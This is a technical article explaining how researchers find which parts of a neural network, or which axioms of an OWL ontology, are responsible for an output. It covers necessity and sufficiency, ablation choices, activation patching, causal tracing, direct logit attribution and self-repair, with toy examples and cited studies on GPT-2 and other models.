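# Finding which parts of a neural network or an OWL ontology are responsible for an output

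## What it means for a part to be responsible for an output

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output using a very large number of numerical weights set by training. An ontology, in computing, is a collection of logical statements about a subject, from which a program can draw conclusions that nobody wrote down. The two technologies have little in common, but when a network gives a wrong answer or an ontology implies something absurd, whoever maintains it wants to know which parts led to the result. Researchers on neural networks call the search for those parts component attribution, which is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computation. People who work on ontologies call the search axiom pinpointing.

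### How a transformer computes its output

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, a running vector at each position in the text that every later part of the network reads from and adds to. The network consists of layers, and each layer has an attention module followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Writing h₀ for the starting vectors, the first layer computes

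h₁ = h₀ + attention₁(h₀) + MLP₁(h₀ + attention₁(h₀))

and the later layers repeat the pattern. After the last layer the stream therefore equals the starting vectors plus everything that the attention modules and MLPs have added along the way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, call this additive structure central to mechanistic interpretability, because it lets researchers split a computation into contributions from individual parts.

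Attention modules move information between positions. Each module contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head calculates how much weight each position should give to the others, then writes the weighted mixture of their information into the stream. The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (such as replacing negative numbers with zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons.

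A final matrix converts the stream into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The network gives tokens with higher logits a higher probability of coming next. After "John and Mary went out, and Mary gave the keys to", a competent model gives "John" a higher logit than "Mary". Researchers often take the gap between the two, called the logit difference, as the output they want to explain.

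The parts' contributions are added together (apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation), but the parts are not independent. The input to a head in layer 9 includes the output of the heads in layer 5, so changing an early head also changes what later heads contribute.

A component is any part of the network that an experimenter can alter on its own. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) point out in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* that the same transformer can be divided into attention blocks, single heads or single weights, and that the choice depends on the architecture and on how detailed an answer one wants.

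*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares component attribution with feature attribution, which scores pieces of the input, and data attribution, which scores training examples. Suppose that an image classifier labels a husky as a wolf. Feature attribution might identify the snow in the photograph, data attribution the many training pictures of wolves in snow, and component attribution a filter inside the network that responds to white backgrounds. To test these answers, an engineer could cover the snow with grey, retrain the network without those pictures, and switch off the filter. Zhang and colleagues argue that the three fields use much the same techniques and differ mainly in what they score. The three kinds of answer are still not interchangeable, because knowing that snow mattered does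 not tell an engineer which filter to change.

### What an OWL ontology contains

OWL, the Web Ontology Language, is a standard language for writing ontologies. An OWL ontology has classes, such as Koala, and properties, which are relations such as eats. Its statements are called axioms. Description logic, the family of formal logics beneath OWL, has a compact notation for them. The sign ⊑ means "is a subclass of", and ∃eats.Food stands for the class of all things that eat at least one item of food. Six axioms make up a small example:

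| Axiom | Notation | In words |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Koala ⊑ Marsupial | Every koala is a marsupial |
| A2 | Marsupial ⊑ Animal | Every marsupial is an animal |
| A3 | Marsupial ⊑ ∃hasPart.Pouch | Every marsupial has a pouch |
| A4 | Marsupial ⊑ ∃eats.Food | Every marsupial eats some food |
| A5 | Animal ⊑ ∃eats.Food | Every animal eats some food |
| A6 | Granite ⊑ Rock | All granite is rock |

The ontology entails Koala ⊑ ∃eats.Food, although no axiom is specifically about what koalas eat. This follows from A1 (every koala is a marsupial) and A4 (every marsupial eats food). It also follows from A1, A2 (every marsupial is an animal) and A5 (every animal eats food).

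A statement follows from an ontology, or is entailed by it, if the statement is true in every interpretation that makes all the ontology's axioms true. An interpretation fixes a set of objects and assigns each class a set of those objects and each property a set of pairs of them. An axiom such as Koala ⊑ Marsupial is true in an interpretation if every object in Koala is also in Marsupial.

A reasoner, a program that checks entailments, has to handle far more than six axioms. *Syntactic vs. Semantic Locality* (Del Vescovo, Klinov and colleagues, 2012) used 156 ontologies, most of them biomedical, that ranged from 13 to 9,629 axioms. Nobody can find the source of a conclusion in the largest of these by reading. For the logic underlying OWL 2, a reasoner's worst-case running time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the ontology.

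### Three meanings of "responsible"

Calling a part responsible for an output can mean that removing the part changes the output, that the part belongs to a set that is enough to produce the output, or that the part deserves some share of the credit. These definitions give different answers even in very small systems.

Take a network with three neurons and the output

y = max(n1, n2) + n3

and an input on which n1 = n2 = 2 and n3 = 1, so that y = 3. To remove a neuron, set it to 0. Removing n1 alone changes nothing, because n2 still supplies the maximum, and the same holds for n2 with n1 in reserve. Removing both lowers y from 3 to 1. Someone who removed neurons one at a time would conclude that only n3 mattered, although n1 and n2 together account for two thirds of the output.

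Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has two or more causes that would each have been enough alone. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. The same can happen with two neurons if either one is enough to drive a third close to its maximum.

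How often this happens in real networks is less clear. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown strict overdetermination in a large language model, and that components with similar effects usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, have since reported something close to it in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. They sorted the connections between components into AND, OR and ADDER gates and cut one or two connections at a time. Cutting a single connection into an OR gate hardly altered the output. At ADDER gates, cutting one connection already had an effect and cutting two together had a significantly larger one, as expected of connections that contribute independently. The connections into an OR gate nearly always came from components with the same function, which suggests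 that these components can stand in for one another. Unlike in the toy network, the effect of cutting one connection into an OR gate was not exactly zero, but an experimenter who keeps only effects above some threshold will still miss these connections.

The effect of removing a part also depends on the state of the other parts. In the toy network, removing n1 doesn't change the output when n2 = 2, but lowers it by 2 when n2 = 0. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan and Arbour, 2026) shows that the standard measurement mixes a component's own effect with these interactions. As a result, the effects of some components in GPT-2's circuit for the John-and-Mary task seemed inflated, and other components did not show up.

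The koala ontology behaves the same way. Deleting A4 doesn't remove Koala ⊑ ∃eats.Food, because the route through A2 and A5 still works. Deleting A2 or A5 doesn't remove it either, because of A4. A1 is the only one of the six axioms whose deletion alone removes the entailment.

We can find the hidden parts by asking which sets of parts are enough to produce the output. With everything else at zero, n1 and n3 give y = 3, and so do n2 and n3. In the ontology, {A1, A4} is enough for the entailment, and so is {A1, A2, A5}. These sets are informative only if they are minimal. {A1, A4, A6} is also enough, so without this requirement A6, a fact about granite, would count as partly responsible for a conclusion about what koalas eat. A minimal set of axioms that is enough for an entailment is called a justification.

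Because a network's outputs can vary by degree, Barez and colleagues score both necessity and sufficiency. A set's necessity is the fraction of the output lost when the set is removed, and its sufficiency is the fraction that remains when everything else is removed. The scores for the toy network are as follows.

| Set | y without the set | Necessity | y with only the set | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
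| {n1} | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| {n3} | 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| {n1, n2} | 1 | 2/3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| {n1, n3} | 2 | 1/3 | 3 | 1 |

The last row shows why claims to have found "the" mechanism need caution. {n1, n3} reproduces the output completely, yet two thirds of the output remain without it, because {n2, n3} is an equally good answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that removing a circuit (a subset of components and connections) and seeing the behaviour change shows an effect of that particular removal, but not whether the circuit is the only place where the behaviour arises.

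The simplest way to assign credit is to give every component a fixed score and predict the effect of removing several by adding their scores. No such scores fit the toy network exactly. Removing n1 or n2 alone changes nothing, so both scores would have to be 0, but removing both lowers the output by 2. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch but still use additive scores, because the sums predicted the effects of removals well in their tests on large vision and language models.

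One can instead ask only that the shares add up to the whole output and that interchangeable parts receive equal shares. Then n1 and n2 split their joint 2, n3 keeps its 1, and each neuron gets 1. (The Shapley value, a part's average marginal contribution over all orders of adding the parts, gives the same result.)

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a part's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the result depend on that part. The degrees need not add up to any particular total. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five voters must switch sides before any one remaining vote becomes decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6. In a 6–5 result, each winning vote is already decisive and has degree 1.

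The measure applies to both toy systems if removal is the only permitted change. For the result y = 3, n3 has degree 1, while n1 and n2 each have degree 1/2 because one other neuron must be removed before either becomes decisive. For the entailment about koalas, A1 has degree 1. A2, A4 and A5 have degree 1/2, and A3 and A6 have degree 0. Chockler and Halpern leave intentions and alternative courses of action out of their definition, so it does not settle moral responsibility, but that question does not arise for neurons or axioms.

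### Adding an axiom and adding a component

So far the two systems have run in parallel. They part company when something is added.

Adding an axiom to an ontology never removes an entailment, a property called monotonicity. A new axiom can only rule out interpretations, and a statement that was true in all of them is still true in those that remain. This holds even if the new axiom contradicts an existing conclusion. If an editor adds "no koala eats any food" to the six axioms, the ontology still entails that every koala eats some food. It now also entails that there are no koalas, since only an empty class can satisfy both statements. An editor has to delete or weaken an axiom to remove a conclusion.

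Monotonicity also makes minimal sets easy to recognise. If a set of axioms is enough, and dropping any single one of them breaks the entailment, then no smaller selection from the set can be enough either. (If one were, adding axioms back until only one was missing would preserve the entailment, and that contradicts the test.)

A network has no such guarantee, because components can counteract each other. If we extend the toy network to y = max(n1, n2) + n3 + n4 + n5, with n4 = −4 and n5 = 4, the full output is still 3, and {n1, n3} still produces 3 by itself. Adding n4 to that pair changes the output to −1, which reverses the answer if a positive output means "yes" and a negative one means "no".

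The quick test for minimality also fails. The set {n2, n3, n4, n5} gives 3, and removing only n2, n3, n4 or n5 changes the output to 1, 2, 7 or −1 respectively. A search that drops one neuron at a time would stop at this set, although {n2, n3} is enough.

Some components in real models push against an output. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied an attention head in GPT-2 small that mainly lowers logits. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because the word has just appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this mechanism, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions across a large sample of web text. The head improves predictions across ordinary text, but in the John-and-Mary task it works against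 the right answer, which is a name copied from earlier in the sentence, so whether it helps or hinders depends on the output being explained.

Removing a part also means different things in the two systems. Deleting A4 leaves an ordinary ontology with five axioms. Setting a neuron to zero leaves the neuron in place, with a value that the rest of the network may seldom or never have received from it in training. Overriding a component in this way is usually called ablation, and Shah and colleagues write, "Ablation is not removal". The result of the experiment depends partly on the replacement value.

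Researchers can recover monotonicity for networks by testing circuits more strictly. A circuit is faithful if it agrees with the full network's behaviour, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calls a test of faithfulness monotonic if enlarging a passing circuit never makes it fail. The paper proves that a test is monotonic when it covers a sufficiently rich range of values for the components outside the circuit, including every mixture of the values those components can take. Dropping parts one at a time then does end in a minimal circuit.

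The stricter test can require larger circuits, as it does in the five-neuron network. {n1, n3} no longer passes, because one of the mixtures has n4 at −4 and n5 at 0, which makes the output −1. If each neuron can take either its original value or zero, the smallest circuits that guarantee an output of 3 are {n1, n3, n4, n5} and {n2, n3, n4, n5}, twice the size of the pairs that were enough before.

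## Choosing the output, the parts and the replacement value in a network

Before measuring anything in a network, a researcher has to choose a number to represent the output, the parts to test, and a value to replace each part's original value. These choices can change which parts look responsible. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies of circuits and found that no two had used the same procedure.

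### Output measures

A function called softmax turns a language model's logits into probabilities. If the logits are z₁, z₂ and so on, token i gets the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

An experimenter can track the probability p of the right answer, its loss (−ln p, which training reduces), or the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. A common choice for image classifiers is the correct-class margin, the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. This is also a logit difference, but the experiment can change which wrong class it uses.

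Suppose only two tokens have any real chance of coming next, and d is the logit difference between them. The formula then reduces to p = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). The table shows what happens when a component adds 2 to d from three starting points.

| d before | d after | Probability of the right answer | Change in probability | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −4 | 0.2% → 1.8% | +1.6 points | −1.98 |
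| −1 | 1 | 26.9% → 73.1% | +46.2 points | −1.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 98.2% → 99.8% | +1.6 points | −0.02 |

The component raises the logit difference by 2 in every row, but by probability it looks about thirty times as important in the middle row as in the others. Loss changes noticeably when the model is badly wrong, but very little once the right answer is ahead. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) regard logits as the more natural unit because components' contributions add up in the logits but not in the probabilities. When several measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

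Measuring the output by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, changed the repeated name in John-and-Mary sentences so that the other name became the right answer. They then gave one attention head at a time the value it had taken on the original sentence. A head that works against the original answer should lower that answer's probability, but changing the name had already reduced this probability to 0.03 on average, so it could fall very little further. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean, which put the lower cut-off at −0.027. One of the two heads known to work against the right answer scored −0.022 and was missed, whereas both were detected using the logit difference.

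The choice of output measure can change where a computation appears to happen. An earlier study proposed that GPT-2 XL looks up facts at the last token of the subject, such as the end of "The Eiffel Tower". When Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs five layers at a time, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times the total at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

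The logit difference rises when the wrong answer's logit falls, so a change that merely damages the network can look like an improvement. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately. The difference is also unaffected by a component that raises the logits of "John" and "Mary" equally, which is useful for studying how the model chooses between the names. A researcher who wants to know why the model produces a name at all could instead use loss or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token before and after the change. But KL divergence also registers changes unrelated to the task. Accuracy is the crudest measure because it registers a component's effect only if the component moves an answer into or out of first place.

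The order of averaging also affects the score. Suppose a full network has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and an altered network has 2 and 1. The averages are 2.25 and 1.5, so the altered network seems to keep 67% of the behaviour. But the percentages for the separate prompts are 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Miller and colleagues retested GPT-2 small's circuit for the John-and-Mary task and also got substantially higher scores when they calculated a percentage for each prompt before averaging.

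### Layers, heads, neurons and latents

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, 144 attention heads and 36,864 neurons. Testing parts one at a time takes a separate run for each, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large parts and moving to smaller ones. However, a finer division can change the result as well as add detail.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared two levels of detail on six tasks and five models. At the coarse level, each model had 234 to 1,188 parts, which were attention heads and whole MLP blocks. At the fine level, each had 229,376 to 350,208 parts, which were single neurons. For each of 1,000 inputs per task, they estimated every part's importance and kept the top 10%.

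The coarse circuits were stable across inputs. In the median case, 88.6% of the circuit for one input consisted of parts that appeared in the circuits of at least half the inputs. But these circuits were barely specific to the task. Zeroing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit (5.4 points with a second scoring method). Zeroing a task's own neurons damaged performance on that task far more than zeroing another task's neurons, but only 3.9% of a typical input's neuron circuit appeared in the circuits of at least half the inputs. A finding that some MLP block matters for arithmetic may therefore be true but uninformative, since the same block may matter for almost everything.

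Neurons can be hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers have turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network that learns to rebuild an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions, called latents, often respond to a recognisable topic or pattern. The sum is only approximate, so an unlabelled error term remains. Whoever trains the SAE chooses the number of latents.

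Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether the detour is necessary. They gave Meta's Llama 3.1 8B four sets of sentence beginnings that call for a singular or plural verb. For example, "The parents" should lead to "are", and "The parent" to "is". For each set, they scored the neurons on 300 such pairs and kept the highest-scoring ones. On 40 new pairs, they set all other neurons to their average values and measured how much of the logit difference between the verb forms remained. They also set only the chosen neurons to their average values to see whether the difference disappeared.

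About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests, matching the best results with SAE latents. Part of the improvement over earlier work came from using neurons instead of the MLP's output vector, which is taken after the second matrix. Previous comparisons had mostly used that vector, and Arora and colleagues needed circuits about 100 times larger with it. They suggest that neurons make better units because the MLP's nonlinear function acts on each one separately, while each number in the output vector mixes many neurons. The rest of the improvement came from a newer scoring method, which closed the remaining gap with SAE latents. Only neurons were candidates in this test, and the attention heads kept working normally, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism of verb agreement.

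Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 high-scoring ones and sorted them into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Altering the "state" group left the top answer unchanged, so a plausible label did not guarantee a visible effect. On the benchmark *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), SAE latents were also no better than the ordinary dimensions of a network's vectors for locating specific concepts.

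The number of neurons that seem responsible for an output depends partly on how their contributions are totalled. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, scored individual units (neurons and attention channels) in 18 models. By absolute size of contribution, a single prediction depended on between 3,000 and 200,000 units. Most of the absolute total consisted of positive and negative contributions that cancel. Measured against the net contribution, 53 units accounted for 90% of a prediction in a model with GPT-2 small's architecture. Keeping only eight units at the position of the prediction, and zeroing the others there, still produced the same token.

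### Components of the weights

Heads and neurons are units of a network's design, and nothing forces training to put one computation in each. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide the weights themselves. They write each weight matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where each uvᵀ is a matrix made from two vectors and Δ is a small remainder. Applied to an input vector x, one of these subcomponents gives (v·x)u. It measures how far x points along v, then writes that amount of u.

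Many such sums equal the same matrix, so the method needs a way to choose among them. An additional network estimates each subcomponent's importance at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training favours sums in which few subcomponents are important at once and shrinking the unimportant ones, in any combination, barely changes the output. It tries both random combinations and combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible. Two parts that cancel each other out, such as n4 and n5 in the five-neuron network, both count as important, as they do in the stricter test of circuits.

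Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 weight matrices (leaving out the ones that convert tokens to vectors and back) into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these were still in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 at each position. Some of the results did not match the units researchers usually study. For example, one pair of subcomponents made several heads in the same layer attend to recent tokens, a behaviour researchers would normally credit to a single "previous token head".

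The number of subcomponents in use also seems to depend more on the network than on the experimenter's settings. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available eightfold, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, transcoders, which are SAE-like models that imitate an MLP's computation, used more latents whenever more were available.

The division is still far from exact. The original model had a loss of 2.71 on new text. With only the subcomponents rated above zero, the loss was 2.94, which the original had reached after 11.8% of its training computation. Unimportant subcomponents should be able to shrink in any combination with little effect on the output, but this is only loosely true. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25.3. Bushnaq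 and colleagues argue that a division doesn't necessarily need to resist such searches completely to be desirable, but they describe theirs as clearly not robust at 160 steps. The model is also more than 100 times smaller than the one in which Arora and colleagues traced neurons.

### Replacement values

With the parts chosen, the experimenter needs something to put in their place. Five replacements are common or have been proposed as improvements:

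| Method | Value given to the component |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero |
| Mean ablation | Its average over a dataset |
| Resample ablation | Its value on another input, drawn at random |
| Counterfactual ablation | Its value on an altered version of the same input |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that keeps the output closest, on average, to the original |

Suppose a neuron's activation averages 2.5 and stays between 2.4 and 2.6 on every input, and the neuron adds twice its activation to the logit difference. Setting the activation to zero lowers the logit difference by about 5, while setting it to 2.5 changes the logit difference by at most 0.2. Both results are correct, because the output depends heavily on the neuron's constant contribution but hardly at all on how its activation varies between inputs. An engineer who wants to delete the neuron to save computation must either accept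 the drop of 5 or add a constant elsewhere to make up for it. Someone who wants to know why the network's output differs between inputs can ignore the neuron.

Miller and colleagues show the same split in a tiny transformer built directly from a program, so its workings are known. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zeroing the connection destroys that information but resampling leaves it intact, so the connection belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. An earlier study used the zero-ablation circuit to test three search algorithms that relied on resampling, and concluded that they missed part of the circuit. All three were perfect when adapted to score connections and compared with the resample-ablation circuit.

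Mean ablation can still give a neuron a value that it never normally takes. For example, a neuron that is 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the other half has a mean of 5. Resampling uses only values that occur, but it may insert information about "Alice" from another input into a computation about John and Mary. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which may make later parts treat the input as a different one or give them contradictory information.

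Optimal ablation aims to minimize spoofing by replacing a component with the constant that does the least damage, which Li and Janson search for by gradient descent. Random values unrelated to the input can't do better, because their average damage can't be lower than the damage from the best single value. In GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing for the median component, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. On this account, most of the damage the standard methods measured came from the replacement. Optimal ablation doesn't settle which value is right for every purpose, though. Like mean ablation, it would barely change the neuron near 2.5 and so give it almost no importance.

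The choice of ablation method can decide a study's conclusion. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits seemed to work slightly better on the band of inputs they came from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation and in none under mean ablation, and it vanished under zero ablation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the methods as different doses of one intervention, and notes that specialised units rarely have a resting value of zero.

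### How the counterfactual input shapes the task

Counterfactual ablation lets the experimenter choose which information to change. Suppose the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Heimersheim and Nanda point out that swapping in values from "The Louvre is in" reveals the components that deal with the landmark, while swapping in values from an Italian version reveals those that deal with the language. A component that takes the same value on the original and replacement prompts has no effect when swapped, however much the model relies on it. For instance, neither replacement prompt would reveal a component that only detects that the sentence is about a place.

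The choice of alteration therefore helps define the task. In the John-and-Mary sentences, GPT-2 small has three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda altered only the second mention of the repeated name, they detected at most one of the three. When they altered the two names in the opening clause instead, in the same model and sentences, almost every method detected all three. Altering the second mention mainly changes which of the two names is correct, while altering the opening names exposes the parts that handle the names themselves.

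In a related example from Mueller and colleagues, the altered sentence contains a randomly chosen name, and the output measure compares the correct name with that one. The experiment then tests whether the model ranks the correct name above a random one. Producing the correct name is a different task and may involve other components. Miller and colleagues accordingly recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if that decision is taken as given.

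A well-chosen counterfactual keeps most of the sentence the same, so it avoids much of the spoofing that random replacements cause. However, the replacement value still carries information about the original sentence, so the experiment measures only part of what the component contributes. The method also requires a suitable altered sentence, usually one whose tokens match the original's in number and position. Such sentences are easy to write for names and verb endings, but Li and Janson note that they may be difficult or impossible to construct for broader behaviours.

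## Removing or swapping a part and measuring the change

After choosing the output measure, the components to test and the replacement value, the researcher runs the network, runs it again with one component's value replaced, and compares the outputs. This is called activation patching if the replacement is the value the component takes on another input, and ablation if it is zero or an average.

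### Activation patching on one sentence

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the John-and-Mary task, in which a language model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary", the indirect object. They found that GPT-2 small gave the right name a logit 3.56 higher than the other name, on average, across 100,000 such sentences.

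Patching one attention head takes four steps. The logit differences here are made up for illustration.

1. **Clean run.** Run the network on the sentence. The logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" is 3.
2. **Counterfactual run.** Run it on "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", and store the output of every component. The right answer is now "John", and the logit difference, still Mary minus John, is −3.
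3. **Patched run.** Run the first sentence again, but overwrite the chosen head's output with the stored one. Everything after the head computes as usual from the altered residual stream.
4. **Comparison.** The logit difference is now 1.8, so the swap lowered it by 1.2. The gap between the first two runs was 6, which makes the normalised effect 1.2/6 = 0.2.

As a formula, with LD for the logit difference:

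normalised effect = (LD clean − LD patched) / (LD clean − LD counterfactual)

A score of 0 means the swap didn't change the output, and 1 means it moved the output all the way to the counterfactual output. A head that pushes the model away from the right answer gets a negative score, because replacing the head's output raises the logit difference.

A researcher can also do the reverse, inserting a clean value into the counterfactual run and measuring how much of the original answer returns. The two directions can disagree. Suppose a toy network computes y = max(n1, n2) + n3, the clean values are 2, 2 and 1, and the counterfactual values are all 0. Inserting the counterfactual n1 into the clean run is the same as removing n1, and it leaves y at 3. Inserting the clean n1 into the counterfactual run raises y from 0 to 2, which is two thirds of the gap. If the network took the minimum of n1 and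 n2 instead, inserting one counterfactual value into the clean run would reduce that term to 0, but inserting one clean value into the counterfactual run would not restore it. Patching into the clean run therefore finds parts that are necessary for the output, while patching into the counterfactual run finds parts that can restore it on their own.

Patching each component takes a separate forward pass, in addition to the two initial runs, so patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 146 runs for one pair of sentences. Patching each head separately at each of the sentence's 14 tokens takes 2,016 patched runs. Researchers repeat the process over many sentence pairs because a score from one pair may reflect the particular names in it.

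### Causal tracing

For some outputs it is easier to spoil the input than to write a matching counterfactual. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, did this to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, and called the method causal tracing. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, so the model loses much of the information about which building the sentence concerns. A third run keeps the noise but resets the residual stream to its clean value after one layer at one token. If P is the probability of "Seattle", then

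total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

The second quantity is "indirect" in the sense that the subject influences the answer by way of the restored state.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, after layer 15 at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6. Meng and colleagues also restored early states while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. The states in the lowest layers then lost their effect, so they must have been acting through the MLPs above them.

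Indirect effects from successive layers cannot be added up, because the state after layer 15 already includes whatever was in the state after layer 14. The results also depend on using probability as the output measure, as Zhang and Nanda showed. The method is still used, for example in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which applies it to models that fill in masked words and divides each indirect effect by the total effect so that 100% means full recovery. However, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that tracing effects hardly predict which edits succeed in changing a fact.

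### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution scores every component from a single run, but it measures something narrower. The final residual stream is the sum of the starting vector and the components' outputs c₁, c₂ and so on. The network divides this sum by a scale s, as part of layer normalisation, and takes its dot product with a vector w for each token in the vocabulary. If s keeps its value from the run, component i contributes

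aᵢ = (w_Mary − w_John) · cᵢ / s

to the logit difference, and these contributions add up to the whole difference, apart from a constant. For example, if w_Mary − w_John is (1, −1), a head writes (3, 1) and s is 2, the head contributes (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries. The split can go further, because a head's output is itself a weighted sum over the tokens it reads from. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this to compare how much two parts of a prompt contribute to the next token.

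The number aᵢ is the component's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logits without passing through any other component. Its total effect also includes the changes its output causes in later components. Ablation and ordinary activation patching measure the total effect.

Wang and colleagues needed both kinds of effect to explain the John-and-Mary task. They used a variant called path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes. By patching the direct route to the logits, they identified the three name movers and the two heads that lower the right answer's logit. They then patched the routes from earlier heads into the name movers and found four heads that keep the name movers from attending to "John". Direct logit attribution alone would not have revealed the role of these four heads, because they affect the output through the name movers. Working backwards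 in this way, the team identified a circuit of 26 heads.

The two measurements also complement each other in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026), which studies an eight-layer transformer that solves Sudoku puzzles. Direct logit attribution showed that heads attending to a row, column or box lower the logits of digits already in it and raise those of missing digits. Kniazev and Fijalkow tested whether the network relies on its internal record of which digits are present. They edited this record in the residual stream to indicate that the digit the network was about to place was already in the cell's row, column and box. The network's first choice changed in 99% of cases.

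Direct credit tends to favour late layers, whose outputs have fewer components left to pass through. In a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, Oskin found that the later half of the layers received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. But removing the 16 highest-scoring units in the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half. The bias did not appear in every model Oskin tested, so a fixed correction for depth would not work. A high direct score shows that a component contributes directly towards an answer, but the effect of removing it has to be measured separately.

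### Self-repair

Removing a component can reduce an output by less than the component's direct contribution, because later components can compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this for most prompts and layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model at Google DeepMind. One would expect the total loss to be at least as large as the direct contribution, since removing a component also deprives later components of its output. The prompts asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. In one example, the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output on other prompts, and attention layer 20 then contributed more to the answer than it had in the intact network. Later MLPs that normally lower the answer's logit also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training,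 so dropout does not explain this redundancy.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single heads and ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Someone who looked only at the ablation would credit the head with less than half of its direct effect.

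Rushing and Nanda found that models from several families compensate for the removal of many late attention heads, an effect called self-repair. The compensation was usually incomplete, and it varied greatly between tokens even for the same head. Sometimes it was larger than the removed head's contribution, so removing a head that had supported the prediction improved it. Removing many parts at once also has much less effect than the sum of their direct scores. When Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 units with the highest direct scores, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42% to 50% of that sum.

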